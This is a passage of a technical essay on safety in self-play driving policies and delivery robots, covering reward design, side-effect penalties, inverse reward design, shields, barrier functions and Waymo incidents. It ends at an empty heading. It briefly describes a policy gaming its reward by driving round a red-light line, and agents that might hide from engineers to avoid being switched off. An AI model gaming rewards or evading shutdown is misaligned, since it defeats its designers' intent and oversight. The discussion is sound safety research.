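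The CARLA results are less reassuring about children. A fifth of the policy's infractions there occurred when a pedestrian or cyclist darted from the pavement into the road without reacting to the car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that a policy could avoid these collisions only by overfitting to this type of scene. That may be true of the scripted test, but a child chasing a ball behaves in much the same way. A careful driver who sees a child at the kerb slows down in case the child runs out.

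### What "17.5 years between incidents" measures

The paper also reports that the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. This average comes from a separate test in which 50 copies of the policy drove among one another, all with α set to 3.

The copies were between 2 and 5.5 metres long and at least 1.5 metres wide, so none was the size of a pedestrian. The researchers also removed the random variation in how vehicles respond to the controls, made the traffic lights regular, and increased the vehicles' perceived size by 10 cm on each side. These settings are sensible for a test meant to demonstrate a traffic simulator.

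The paper notes that American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. This shouldn't be compared with the simulated figure as a safety record, because it covers real roads and everyone on them. The simulated figure measures how well careful copies of one driver drive around each other, and it gives no information about pedestrians.

### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

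In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach, aiming to eventually drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city. The simulated traffic included pedestrians who crossed the road along fixed paths, at crosswalks and elsewhere.

A car earned 0.25 for each waypoint. For a collision with another vehicle it received

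R = −C(1 + 0.1v),

with C drawn at random between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, the bracket equals 2, so the largest penalty is 2, or eight waypoints. A car had at most eight waypoints, about five seconds apart, so the worst crash cancelled the waypoint rewards for about 40 seconds of driving. With C at 0.1, a crash cost less than a single waypoint. If C was at least 0.5, a crash also ended the car's run, and it lost whatever it could still have earned.

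Because the weights were random, the researchers could compare penalties of different sizes. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum made no further difference. This is consistent with the warehouse example, where raising the penalty matters only until it outweighs the gain from taking the shortcut.

By contrast, 49% of collisions between cars involved at least one car with a C below 0.1, compared with about 19% expected from random pairs. The other car's C made little difference, which suggests that careful driving gives only limited protection against a careless driver.

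The better of their two policies was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. On the CARLA routes, its collision rates were broadly similar to Gigaflow's. It hit one pedestrian there, who had appeared on the road just in front of it. On Waymax, it collided in 2.20% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

Scale may explain part of that gap. Gigaflow's policy mastered many skills only after 90 million to 1.6 billion kilometres, while the Tartu policy trained on 57 years of driving. But the Tartu group's other policy trained on 630 years and did worse, colliding in 4.32% of scenes, so the type of network matters too. Tartu's maps and rewards also differed from Gigaflow's, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

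### Yielding without a reward for it

The Tartu reward contained nothing specifically about how to treat pedestrians. To find out what the policy had learned, Sisask and colleagues built 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. The car stopped for the pedestrian in 39% of them.

They then had the pedestrian walk across. The car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of scenes, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%.

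Sisask and colleagues count the first two outcomes as yielding, which gives 85%. A contact penalty treats all three outcomes the same if nobody gets hit. Passing close behind someone saves time but is safe only as long as the person keeps walking.

### Around the red light

The policy also learned to run some red lights without a penalty. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses reward if it crosses the line. At some junctions, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the line.

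Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this trick. Most of the others happened because CARLA defines a violation differently and also penalises a car that has passed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. As far as they could tell, Gigaflow modelled red lights in much the same way, yet its policy ran very few. A training run can therefore miss a loophole in the reward, so a clean result from one policy is weak evidence that the reward has none.

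In this case the penalty made the driving more dangerous, because a car that ran the red light in its own lane would not have met oncoming traffic head-on. The researchers propose penalising driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses, which is closer to the outcome that matters. A penalty tied to a person's position in a marked crossing would encourage the same kind of detour.

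### Relying on the other driver

The Tartu cars settled who went first at junctions without following the law. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that should give way. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed its choice in only one encounter.

This works when the policy drives among copies of itself, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both cars braked and stayed stopped because neither would yield. The policy also collided twice because it failed to give way at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely reasons their policies performed worse than Gigaflow.

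Gigaflow's random weights and inattentive drivers were meant to prevent this. The Tartu training also had random weights, but apparently not inattentive drivers, so random weights alone may not be enough.

### More scenes and a little human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used an even simpler reward, with only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They took road layouts, starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic and trained the driving agent by self-play. In the test, the other road users replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car.

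The policy collided in 25.2% of test scenes after training on 10 scenes, and in about 2% after training on 50,000. The collision penalty was −1 throughout, so the improvement came entirely from training on more roads and starting situations.

They also tried adding human data. First they trained a small network to imitate recorded human drivers. Then they trained the driving policy π by self-play while pulling it towards the imitator π_h, by minimising

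L(π) = L_RL(π) + λ E[D_KL(π_h(·|o) ‖ π(·|o))].

L_RL is the ordinary self-play loss, D_KL measures how much the two networks' action probabilities differ for an observation o, and λ, set to 0.075, controls how strongly the imitator influences the policy. The average covers observations the policy encounters in self-play, so the imitator also influences how the policy acts in situations that no human driver recorded.

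The table gives the share of runs with an at-fault collision on the 200 test scenes in which road users' paths crossed most often.

| Training scenes | No human data | 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Varied training scenes accounted for most of the reduction in collisions, but more variety stopped helping at around 10,000 scenes. Adding half an hour of human driving data then removed almost half of the remaining collisions. On a random sample of 10,000 test scenes, the human data reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for a model trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of recordings.

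Human data seems to correct the kind of private convention the Tartu cars developed. Cornelisse and colleagues report that policies trained with human data left larger gaps and gave way more at junctions. These policies also drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene instead of 3.8, which may explain some of the safety gain.

Policies trained directly against the recordings did even better on them, with at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes. But those policies did worse among copies of themselves, at 0.8% to 1.2%.

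The study provides little evidence about pedestrians. It doesn't report collisions with them separately, and it measures severity by the change in the car's own speed at impact, a standard way to estimate injuries to the people inside. By that formula, a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h changes speed by only about 1.6 mph, so a collision that probably injures the pedestrian seriously would be rated as minor. The human data also came from expert drivers of Waymo's test cars, and half an hour of it is unlikely to include many children running into the road.

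### Pedestrians as learners

*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained pedestrians and cyclists as learning agents, whereas Gigaflow's pedestrians were small cars and Tartu's followed fixed paths. Pedestrians in *SHRED* can stop at once and turn on the spot. They lose reward for walking in the road away from a crossing, and the size of this penalty varies from person to person, so some wait at the kerb and others jaywalk. A car earns 1 for reaching a goal. It loses between 2 and 4 for a collision, plus an amount that depends on speed, and the penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian.

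Chang and colleagues tested the resulting driver on InterPlan, a benchmark of unusual situations such as jaywalkers, roadworks and accident sites. The driver scored 67.50 on the official set of 80 scenes, while a policy trained with the same maps and vehicle rewards, but with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists, scored 54.19. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 70.14 and 66.65. The score combines safety with progress and comfort, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from driving more safely around pedestrians.

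The learned pedestrians are still a narrow sample of people. They were all between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall and could move at no more than 3 metres per second, which excludes small children and anyone sprinting. They also lost reward for collisions, which gave them an incentive to avoid the car. The car may have learned to rely on this, as Yao and colleagues' robots did. A useful check would be to make SHRED's pedestrians ignore the car.

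Scripts can add people who don't cooperate to training. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) criticize Gigaflow for leaving jaywalkers, roadworks and crashed cars out of its training, and they add all three to theirs. On nuPlan, their policy scored 99.02 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 98.4 for Gigaflow. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the jaywalkers, but the result does suggest that scripted encounters and self-play work well together.

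### Seeing through parked vans

All these policies train on lists of objects because rendering images is too slow. According to Wu and colleagues, simulators that render camera images run at tens of frames per second, while their own simulator runs 1.3 million agent steps per second on one graphics processor. One simulator running at 50 frames per second would need more than 600 years to complete Gigaflow's trillion steps.

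Engineers can instead add vision after training the policy. Chang and colleagues cite TerraTransfer, which connects a self-play policy to a network already trained on images. The policy then does not have to learn to drive from pixels, but it depends on the image network to detect people. If that network misses children as often as the detectors in Li and colleagues' tests did, the policy will not protect the missed children, even if it avoids every object the network detects.

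Hidden people are a separate problem, because Gigaflow does not model one object blocking the view of another. The policy always receives information about the nearest road users, so if a child stood behind a parked van, its input would include the child's position. It could slow down when someone was there and drive past quickly when nobody was, so no penalty would teach it to slow down wherever someone might be hidden.

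Gigaflow's policy did well on the recorded benchmarks, even though their object lists came from real sensors, with gaps and with obstacles that appeared at the last moment. This is somewhat reassuring, but the scenes lasted only 8 to 14 seconds each, and a good average over them is little evidence of how the policy would respond to a child hidden behind a van. Wu and colleagues' simulator can add sensor noise and drop objects from the list, but this option is off by default. Sisask and colleagues conclude that they will have to train with hidden objects and detection errors before their policy can work on real streets.

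## Harms that no penalty names

The delivery robot loses 100 units of reward for touching a person. If it bumps a loaded trolley that rolls into a worker's ankle, it loses nothing, because it touched only the trolley. On the street, it might leave a parcel on a wheelchair ramp, or leave a playground gate open after pushing through it, so that a toddler could wander out. Neither would reduce its reward, even if its detector and its driving were perfect.

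The designers can add a penalty for each of these harms once they notice it. But if they penalise the robot when a trolley hits someone, it may still nudge a ladder with a worker on it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider it practically impossible to identify every side effect at design time, because the same kind of system ends up in many settings.

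A reward function gives a value of zero to everything it leaves out. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes an earlier warning that an agent maximizing such a function might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. For example, if an agent loses 1 point per step and nothing for knocking over a ladder, its best policy is to knock the ladder over when that saves a step. In 2023, a US Air Force officer told a widely repeated story about a drone that loses points for killing its operator and so destroys the operator's communication tower. The story was only a thought experiment, and the Air Force ran no such simulation, according to *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023).

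### Penalising large changes of any kind

A *side-effect penalty* reduces the agent's reward for changing the world more than its task requires, without needing a list of forbidden changes. Turner and colleagues introduced one of the best-known versions, *attainable utility preservation*. It relies on the observation that serious damage usually affects many goals at once. Breaking a factory machine, for example, hampers every goal that needs the machine.

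The designer first chooses some auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions that may have nothing to do with the task and can even be random. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the highest discounted return it could earn for that goal after taking action a in state s. The program compares this with Qᵢ(s, ∅), the same quantity if the agent does nothing for one step, and adds up the differences:

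Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

It then divides by Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter, and subtracts the result from the task reward R with a weight λ:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals. It only loses reward for changing how well it could pursue them.

Suppose the delivery robot can save one step by knocking a stack of boxes across a side aisle. If it does nothing, its five auxiliary goals are worth 10, 8, 6, 12 and 4, a total of 40. With the side aisle blocked, they are worth 10, 3, 0, 12 and 3. The changes add up to 12, which is 0.3 of the total. With a weight of 10, the robot loses 3 units of reward to save 1, so it does better to go round the boxes, even though nobody wrote a penalty for knocking them over.

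The formula penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that hides from engineers who are about to switch it off keeps its ability to pursue its goals, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, a person paces back and forth across the agent's route, and contact removes the person from the grid. An ordinary agent went straight to its goal and bumped into the person. Agents with the side-effect penalty and 30 random auxiliary goals reached the goal without touching the person, although their reward had no term for people.

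The agents avoided the person for the same reason they avoided wedging a crate into a corner in another grid world. Either event would have permanently changed the grid and, as a result, the value of many random goals. The method therefore needs no concept of a person, but it also gives people no special importance.

### Tuning the weight in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from the grid worlds, which had only dozens of states, to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent walks around the grid and earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns, which do not affect the reward. Some are so fragile that the agent can disrupt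 them just by walking past.

Random goals over billions of states would be too hard to learn, so the researchers trained a network to compress each view of the game into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to raise it, then trained on the task with a penalty for changing its ability to raise the number.

The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with how they would have looked without the agent. The table compares the penalised agent with an ordinary one that used the same learning algorithm.

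| Task | Side effects, relative to the ordinary agent | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more side effects than this method in two of the three tasks without random yellow cells. However, it reduced the task reward. When there were random yellow cells, the agent lost reward for changes it had not caused and usually earned nothing.

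These agents were tested on the same eight levels they trained on. In further runs on the first task, the researchers varied the number of levels, up to a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but the penalised agents still caused fewer than the ordinary agent. This is good evidence that the method works in new layouts, but it doesn't show whether the method works for new kinds of fragile things, because every level contained the same kinds of cell.

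The weight λ had to be within a limited range. When it rose to 0.1 during training, the agent earned 98% of the ordinary agent's reward with just over half the side effects. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties, calls this kind of result the "inaction trap". Its agents never succeeded at their task in any run that had a penalty but no reward for the outcome. The paper recommends adding a reward for doing the right thing, because a penalty teaches the agent only what to avoid.

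In their earlier paper, Turner and colleagues suggested that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does useful work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that lowering the weight by one step might take the agent straight from doing nothing to causing damage.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, which tested a range of weights for a side-effect penalty in SafeLife, supports this objection. When the task was to remove patterns, small weights made little difference to the agent's behaviour. Side effects dropped to near zero only above about 0.35, where performance also fell quickly. No weight gave both good performance and few side effects. In a navigation task, no weight taught the agents to walk through sturdy yellow patterns instead of fragile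 green ones. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be failing to learn that it may brush against a hedge but not against someone on crutches.

### A scratched wall and a hurt child

Attainable utility preservation measures changes in what the agent can do, and an injury to someone else may hardly affect that. Suppose the delivery robot breaks a child's arm. Soon after an ambulance takes the child away, the robot can go everywhere it could go before. If the robot instead leaves a long scratch on a white wall, every later camera image of that wall will be different. If the auxiliary goals are based on camera images, as in SafeLife, the scratch could carry a larger penalty than the injury.

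Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose side-effect penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases. The plant is penalized less for releasing a little toxic waste than a lot of harmless waste. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a lower one still allows the toxic waste. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared seven earlier methods for avoiding side effects and credited only one, which was not attainable utility preservation, with distinguishing mild effects from severe ones.

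A designer can address this by choosing better auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues suggest using goals related to the robot's work, such as handling vases, so that the penalty covers anything that interferes with them. A goal that depends on whether everyone nearby can still walk would cover the trolley and the ladder without naming either. The designer would then list things to protect instead of ways to damage them, which is probably a shorter list. But the designer still has to include people's health, and the robot has to be able to observe it.

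The comparison with doing nothing causes a different problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Suppose the delivery robot is rolling towards a child, and "doing nothing" means leaving the motors as they are. Braking is then compared with a future in which the robot hits the child. If the injury affects the auxiliary goals at all, the robot loses reward for braking, because braking prevents that effect. The designer could define doing nothing as stopping, but that isn't always safe either. Lindner and colleagues consider choosing a safe comparison an open problem for any machine that needs continuous control.

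If the program looks far enough ahead, it penalises the robot for opening the playground gate, because a toddler might get out. But it compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so closing the gate afterwards does not cancel the penalty. Comparing the world with one in which the robot had never acted would give it a reason to close the gate, but also to undo its own work. In one of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, agents that used this comparison rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. A delivery robot might similarly hand over a parcel and then take it away.

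Some newer methods change what counts as a side effect. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only changes that leave things worse than doing nothing for one step would. A robot could then move a fallen bicycle off a wheelchair ramp without penalty, but it could also hide from the engineers.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces general impact with harm. It scores an action a in situation X as

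R(a) = Y(a) − β HR(X; a, a′),

where Y(a) is the outcome, HR is the rate of harm compared with a reference action a′, and β is the weight on harm. If harm means injury to people, a scratched wall no longer counts. But the designer has to choose the reference action, and the robot needs an estimate of how often each action hurts someone. If that estimate comes from a warehouse full of adults, it may be wrong for children.

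*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight during use to keep the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes near a chosen target, much as constrained training adjusts its multiplier. This may suit frequent, minor harms, but the robot would become more careful only after a child got hurt.

Saisubramanian and colleagues have a deployed agent learn a penalty from feedback, such as a person's approval or correction of its actions. The agent then avoids side effects as far as it can without losing more than a set amount of task performance. They limit the method to effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, which matters because the agent puts its task first. As an alternative, they suggest that people change the surroundings. For the delivery robot, this could mean adding a spring that closes the playground gate.

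### Protecting other people's options

An agent could also earn reward for leaving other people able to do what they want. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, and it applies similar reasoning to harm to the person in the agent's care. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues had already tested, in small grid worlds, reward functions based on other people's future welfare.

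Their agent works first, and others use the same space afterwards. Let V(s′) be the return that someone can expect if the agent leaves the world in state s′. Because the agent may not know who will come next or what they will want, it has a set of possible functions V, each with a probability P(V). On its last step, it receives

α₁ r₁ + γ α₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s′),

where r₁ is its own reward and γ the discount factor. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

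They tested this in a simulated kitchen where two cooks work one after the other. The second cook may differ from the first, for example by being shorter or having an allergy. For comparison, they trained an agent that prepared for the same future tasks as if it would do them itself. The table shows what happened to the second cook.

| What the first cook did | Ordinary agent | Prepares for itself | Considers the next cook |
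|---|---|---|---|
| Took salad ingredients from the fridge | Cannot cook | No delay | No delay |
| Prepared food with peanuts | Cannot cook | Cannot cook | No delay |
| Used the salt | Cannot cook | One step longer | No delay |

The second cook was allergic to peanuts. The agent that prepared for itself just cleaned the kitchen, which would have been enough for a cook without allergies. The agent that considered the next cook also disinfected it, which took one more step. In the last test, the agent that prepared for itself put the salt on a high shelf, so the shorter cook needed an extra step to reach it.

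For the delivery robot, this method ranks harms more sensibly than a general measure of impact. Scratching a wall brings little or no penalty because it delays nobody, while breaking a child's leg makes almost everything harder for the child to do. As long as V reflects the injury, the penalty for it is large whether the robot hit the child directly or knocked over a ladder.

The results depend on who is in the set of possible people and how the formula combines their welfare. Suppose the robot saves two steps by leaving a parcel on a wheelchair ramp, which makes a wheelchair user's trip 50 steps longer. If wheelchair users make up 2% of the people who come next, the average loss is 50 × 0.02 = 1 step. With equal caring coefficients, the robot leaves the parcel on the ramp because the average loss is smaller than the two steps it saves. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version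 that considers only the person who would be worst off. The full 50 steps then count, so the robot puts the parcel somewhere else. But if no wheelchair user is in the set, both versions allow the robot to block the ramp.

The agent's behavior also depends on the caring coefficient, α₂. In one test, the agent had to leave a shared key in one of three places. With α₂ at 1, it chose the nearest, which only 40% of the later users could reach. At 5, it chose a place that 80% could reach, and at 25, it walked to the one everybody could reach. In another test, a very high coefficient made the agent carry so much material for the next worker that the average reward of the two fell.

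The researchers warn that the method can cause harm if its model of other people is wrong, and that an agent might avoid finishing its task so that its effects on others are never counted. It is also hard to compare one person's reward with another's. In most of the tests, the agent knew exactly what the next person wanted, and nobody else acted until it had finished. On a street, people are much less predictable, and they move at the same time as a robot does.

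### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence only of what the designer wanted in the training setting. If the training warehouse has no children, a designer who cares about children and one who doesn't could write the same reward, and the robot would behave the same way in either case.

Suppose a path's reward is w · φ, where φ counts how often the path meets each feature of the world, such as a worker or a rack, and w gives each feature a weight. The designer writes weights w̃ for a training world M̃. The method then estimates the probability that the true weights are w:

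P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w).

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that follows the written reward in the training world, and P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃) over all the rewards the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃. Candidate true weights w become more probable if the written reward leads to training behaviour that scores higher under w than the behaviour the alternatives would have produced.

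In a warehouse without children, the count for children is zero under every reward the designer could have written. The numerator and Z(w) therefore both multiply the weight on children by zero, so the written reward provides no information about that weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's uncertainty about the weight on children doesn't change. An ordinary robot would instead treat the missing penalty for hitting a child as a penalty of zero.

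The robot still needs a cautious way to plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of possible weights wᵢ and choose the path ξ that does best when each step gets its worst score from the sample:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ).

Suppose the sampled weights for touching a child are −80, 0 and +60. The planner uses −80, so the robot takes a detour of several steps. If the planner used the average instead, about −7, the robot would touch the child whenever a detour took more than seven extra steps.

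Planning for the worst case requires choosing what gets zero reward, because that choice affects which case is worst. In an initial comparison, assigning zero reward to the average features of the training world worked best. If the starting state gets zero reward instead, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

The researchers tested the method on a grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the written reward favoured short paths and dirt. The test map was 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. A planner that took the reward literally could drive straight through the lava because the reward gave lava no useful weight. This differs from some of the agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which had memorised a route. The cautious planner reliably avoided the lava when the robot had a separate feature for each terrain.

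### When the features hide what is new

Robots rarely have a ready-made feature for something their designers forgot. In a harder version of Lavaland, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, and their typical values depended on the terrain. The designer collected 1,000 examples each of dirt, grass and the target, and fitted a reward to their numbers. Lava's numbers differed from those in the examples, so the robot could recognise that its reward might be wrong there. It avoided lava about as well as before.

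The method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give each lava cell one of these three labels, and there was a good chance it would label at least one as the target. A delivery robot whose detector recognises only workers, trolleys and racks would have the same problem. If the detector labels a small child as a trolley, nothing in the planner's input signals uncertainty, because trolleys were common in the warehouse where it was trained.

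Features that do register novelty can make the robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their planner would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. On a street, almost everything is new to a warehouse robot, including puddles, dogs and fallen leaves. If one route leads through a pile of leaves and the other through the spot where a child is standing, the written reward gives no reason to prefer the leaves. The method can therefore also fail to distinguish minor harms from serious ones, unless the prior gives more weight to harming living things.

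Designers could provide more evidence of what they want by writing a separate reward for each of several environments, which *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines into a single estimate. The delivery robot's designers could write one reward for the warehouse, one for a school entrance and one for a park. The weight on children would then no longer depend on the prior alone. But the designers would have to think of including places with children, just as they would have to think of adding children to the simulator.

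The approach has also been hard to scale, because the inference requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards. The approach assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of the available features. If a robot received only the colour of each patch of ground, probably no weighted sum of colours would describe what the designer wanted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key. A robot that asked about children once could then treat them differently from leaves. Recent work with language-model agents suggests that they need separate training to ask questions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained such agents on examples of correct and incorrect use of software tools, then tested them on new tasks that left it unclear which contact the user meant. None of the trained versions learned to ask. Even a delivery robot that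 does ask may not get an answer in time, because it may be only a second or two away from the child when it sends the question.

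## Run-time safety checks and the record of driverless taxis

A delivery robot that is a second away from hitting a child can't consult its designers in time, but a run-time check may still make it brake. Even if the policy has learned to avoid vests instead of people, the check can stop the robot before it hits anything solid in its path, if the sensors and brakes work as expected. Automatic emergency braking does the same for human drivers.

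### Blocking actions that break a rule

A *shield* is a run-time check that enforces a formal rule, meaning one precise enough for a program to test against a model of the robot's movement. For example, a robot might travel along a pavement divided into cells, moving 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and changing its speed by at most 1 each time. The rule is that it must never enter a cell with a person in it.

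The shield has to check more than the next step. Suppose the robot is moving at speed 1 and there are two free cells between it and someone standing still. If it speeds up to 2, it reaches the last free cell without touching anyone. But it can then slow down only to 1, so its next move would hit the person, and the shield therefore has to block the acceleration.

A program finds such cases in advance by working backwards from the collisions. It marks every state in which all available actions lead to a collision or an already marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. In this example it marks only one state, moving at speed 2 with no free cell ahead. On the street, the shield replaces any action that would lead to a marked state or a collision.

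If the model is correct and the robot starts in an unmarked state, the robot never breaks the rule, whatever the policy proposes. Even an untrained policy that picked actions at random would be safe, though it would deliver few parcels. If the shield also runs during training, the designers should penalise the policy for each action the shield blocks. Otherwise training does little to stop the policy from proposing those actions, and the robot depends entirely on the shield to avoid them.

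The rule is harder to write when people move. Someone can walk into a robot that is standing still, so no shield can rule out contact. A designer can instead require the robot to have stopped by the time of any contact.

### A formula for braking in time

Real robots change speed continuously, and a table of every possible state would be enormous. A *control barrier function* replaces the table with a formula. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The check accepts an action only if

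dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that action and α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it nears zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

Suppose the robot is heading straight for a child who is standing still at distance d. It travels at speed v, can brake at up to b = 2 m/s², and should stop at least half a metre away. Its braking distance is v²/(2b), so the distance it has to spare is

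h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b).

If the robot accelerates at u (negative when it brakes), then dh/dt = −v − vu/b. Substituting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The table shows this limit for a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s, with α = 1 per second.

| Distance to the child | Distance to spare | What the check allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.94 m | Speeding up by at most 0.58 m/s² |
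| 2 m | 0.94 m | Only braking, at 0.75 m/s² or harder |
| 1.06 m | 0 m | Only full braking, at 2 m/s² |

If the policy's action is within the limit, the check does not change it. Otherwise, the check substitutes the closest allowed action. As long as h is not negative, staying within the limit never requires more than full braking, so the robot can always comply.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula, and the distance d comes from the robot's sensors. If they first detect the child at half a metre, h is already negative, and the robot will hit the child at 0.5 m/s even with full braking. Detectors that miss more children than adults would therefore also weaken the check. However, the check doesn't require identifying the object as a child. A laser measurement of something solid is enough, so the check can work even when a camera-based detector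 misclassifies the child as a trolley.

The braking rate b also has to be right. On wet leaves the robot might brake at only 1 m/s², which doubles its stopping distance to about 1.13 metres. If a child stepped out 1.1 metres ahead, the formula would still give a small distance to spare, but the robot would reach the child at about 0.2 m/s.

The formula also assumes that the child stands still. A child running towards the robot at 2 m/s covers 1.5 metres in the 0.75 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the robot would have to begin full braking 2.56 metres away instead of 1.06. The designers can subtract this extra distance from h, but they have to choose a top speed for people. If they based it on warehouse workers who walk at 1 m/s, they would allow only half the extra distance needed. A check that involves no learning can therefore still fail to protect people who were absent from the warehouse.

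Finally, a safe action has to exist. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but stopping on a tram line is dangerous, and braking hard for a child may cause a cyclist behind to crash. If the robot has one barrier for the child and another for the cyclist, there may be no action that satisfies both, so the designer must decide which takes priority.

Few tests of such checks have involved real people. The safety filter that succeeded in all ten of its trials with pedestrians was a network trained on examples, so its behaviour around different people also depends on how well it generalises.

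### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Another kind of check looks for signs that the policy is outside its training distribution. One method trains several copies of a network from different random starting weights. Their outputs are usually similar in situations like those in training and often differ elsewhere, so a large difference can serve as an alarm. Another method measures how far the current observation lies from the nearest training examples. When the alarm goes off, the robot slows down, stops or asks a person for help.

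The designer has to set a threshold for the alarm. If 1% of ordinary warehouse observations exceed it and the robot makes ten observations a second, there will be a false alarm about every ten seconds. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but makes the alarm miss more unfamiliar situations. The designer can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary observations, but this doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of unfamiliar situations. If the network represents a small child much as it represents a trolley, the copies may all predict that the path is safe.

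The response also has to suit the danger. In May 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, issued a recall because its cars might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to drive through, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Asking a person can also fail, because the person may answer wrongly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

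### Waymo's record with pedestrians

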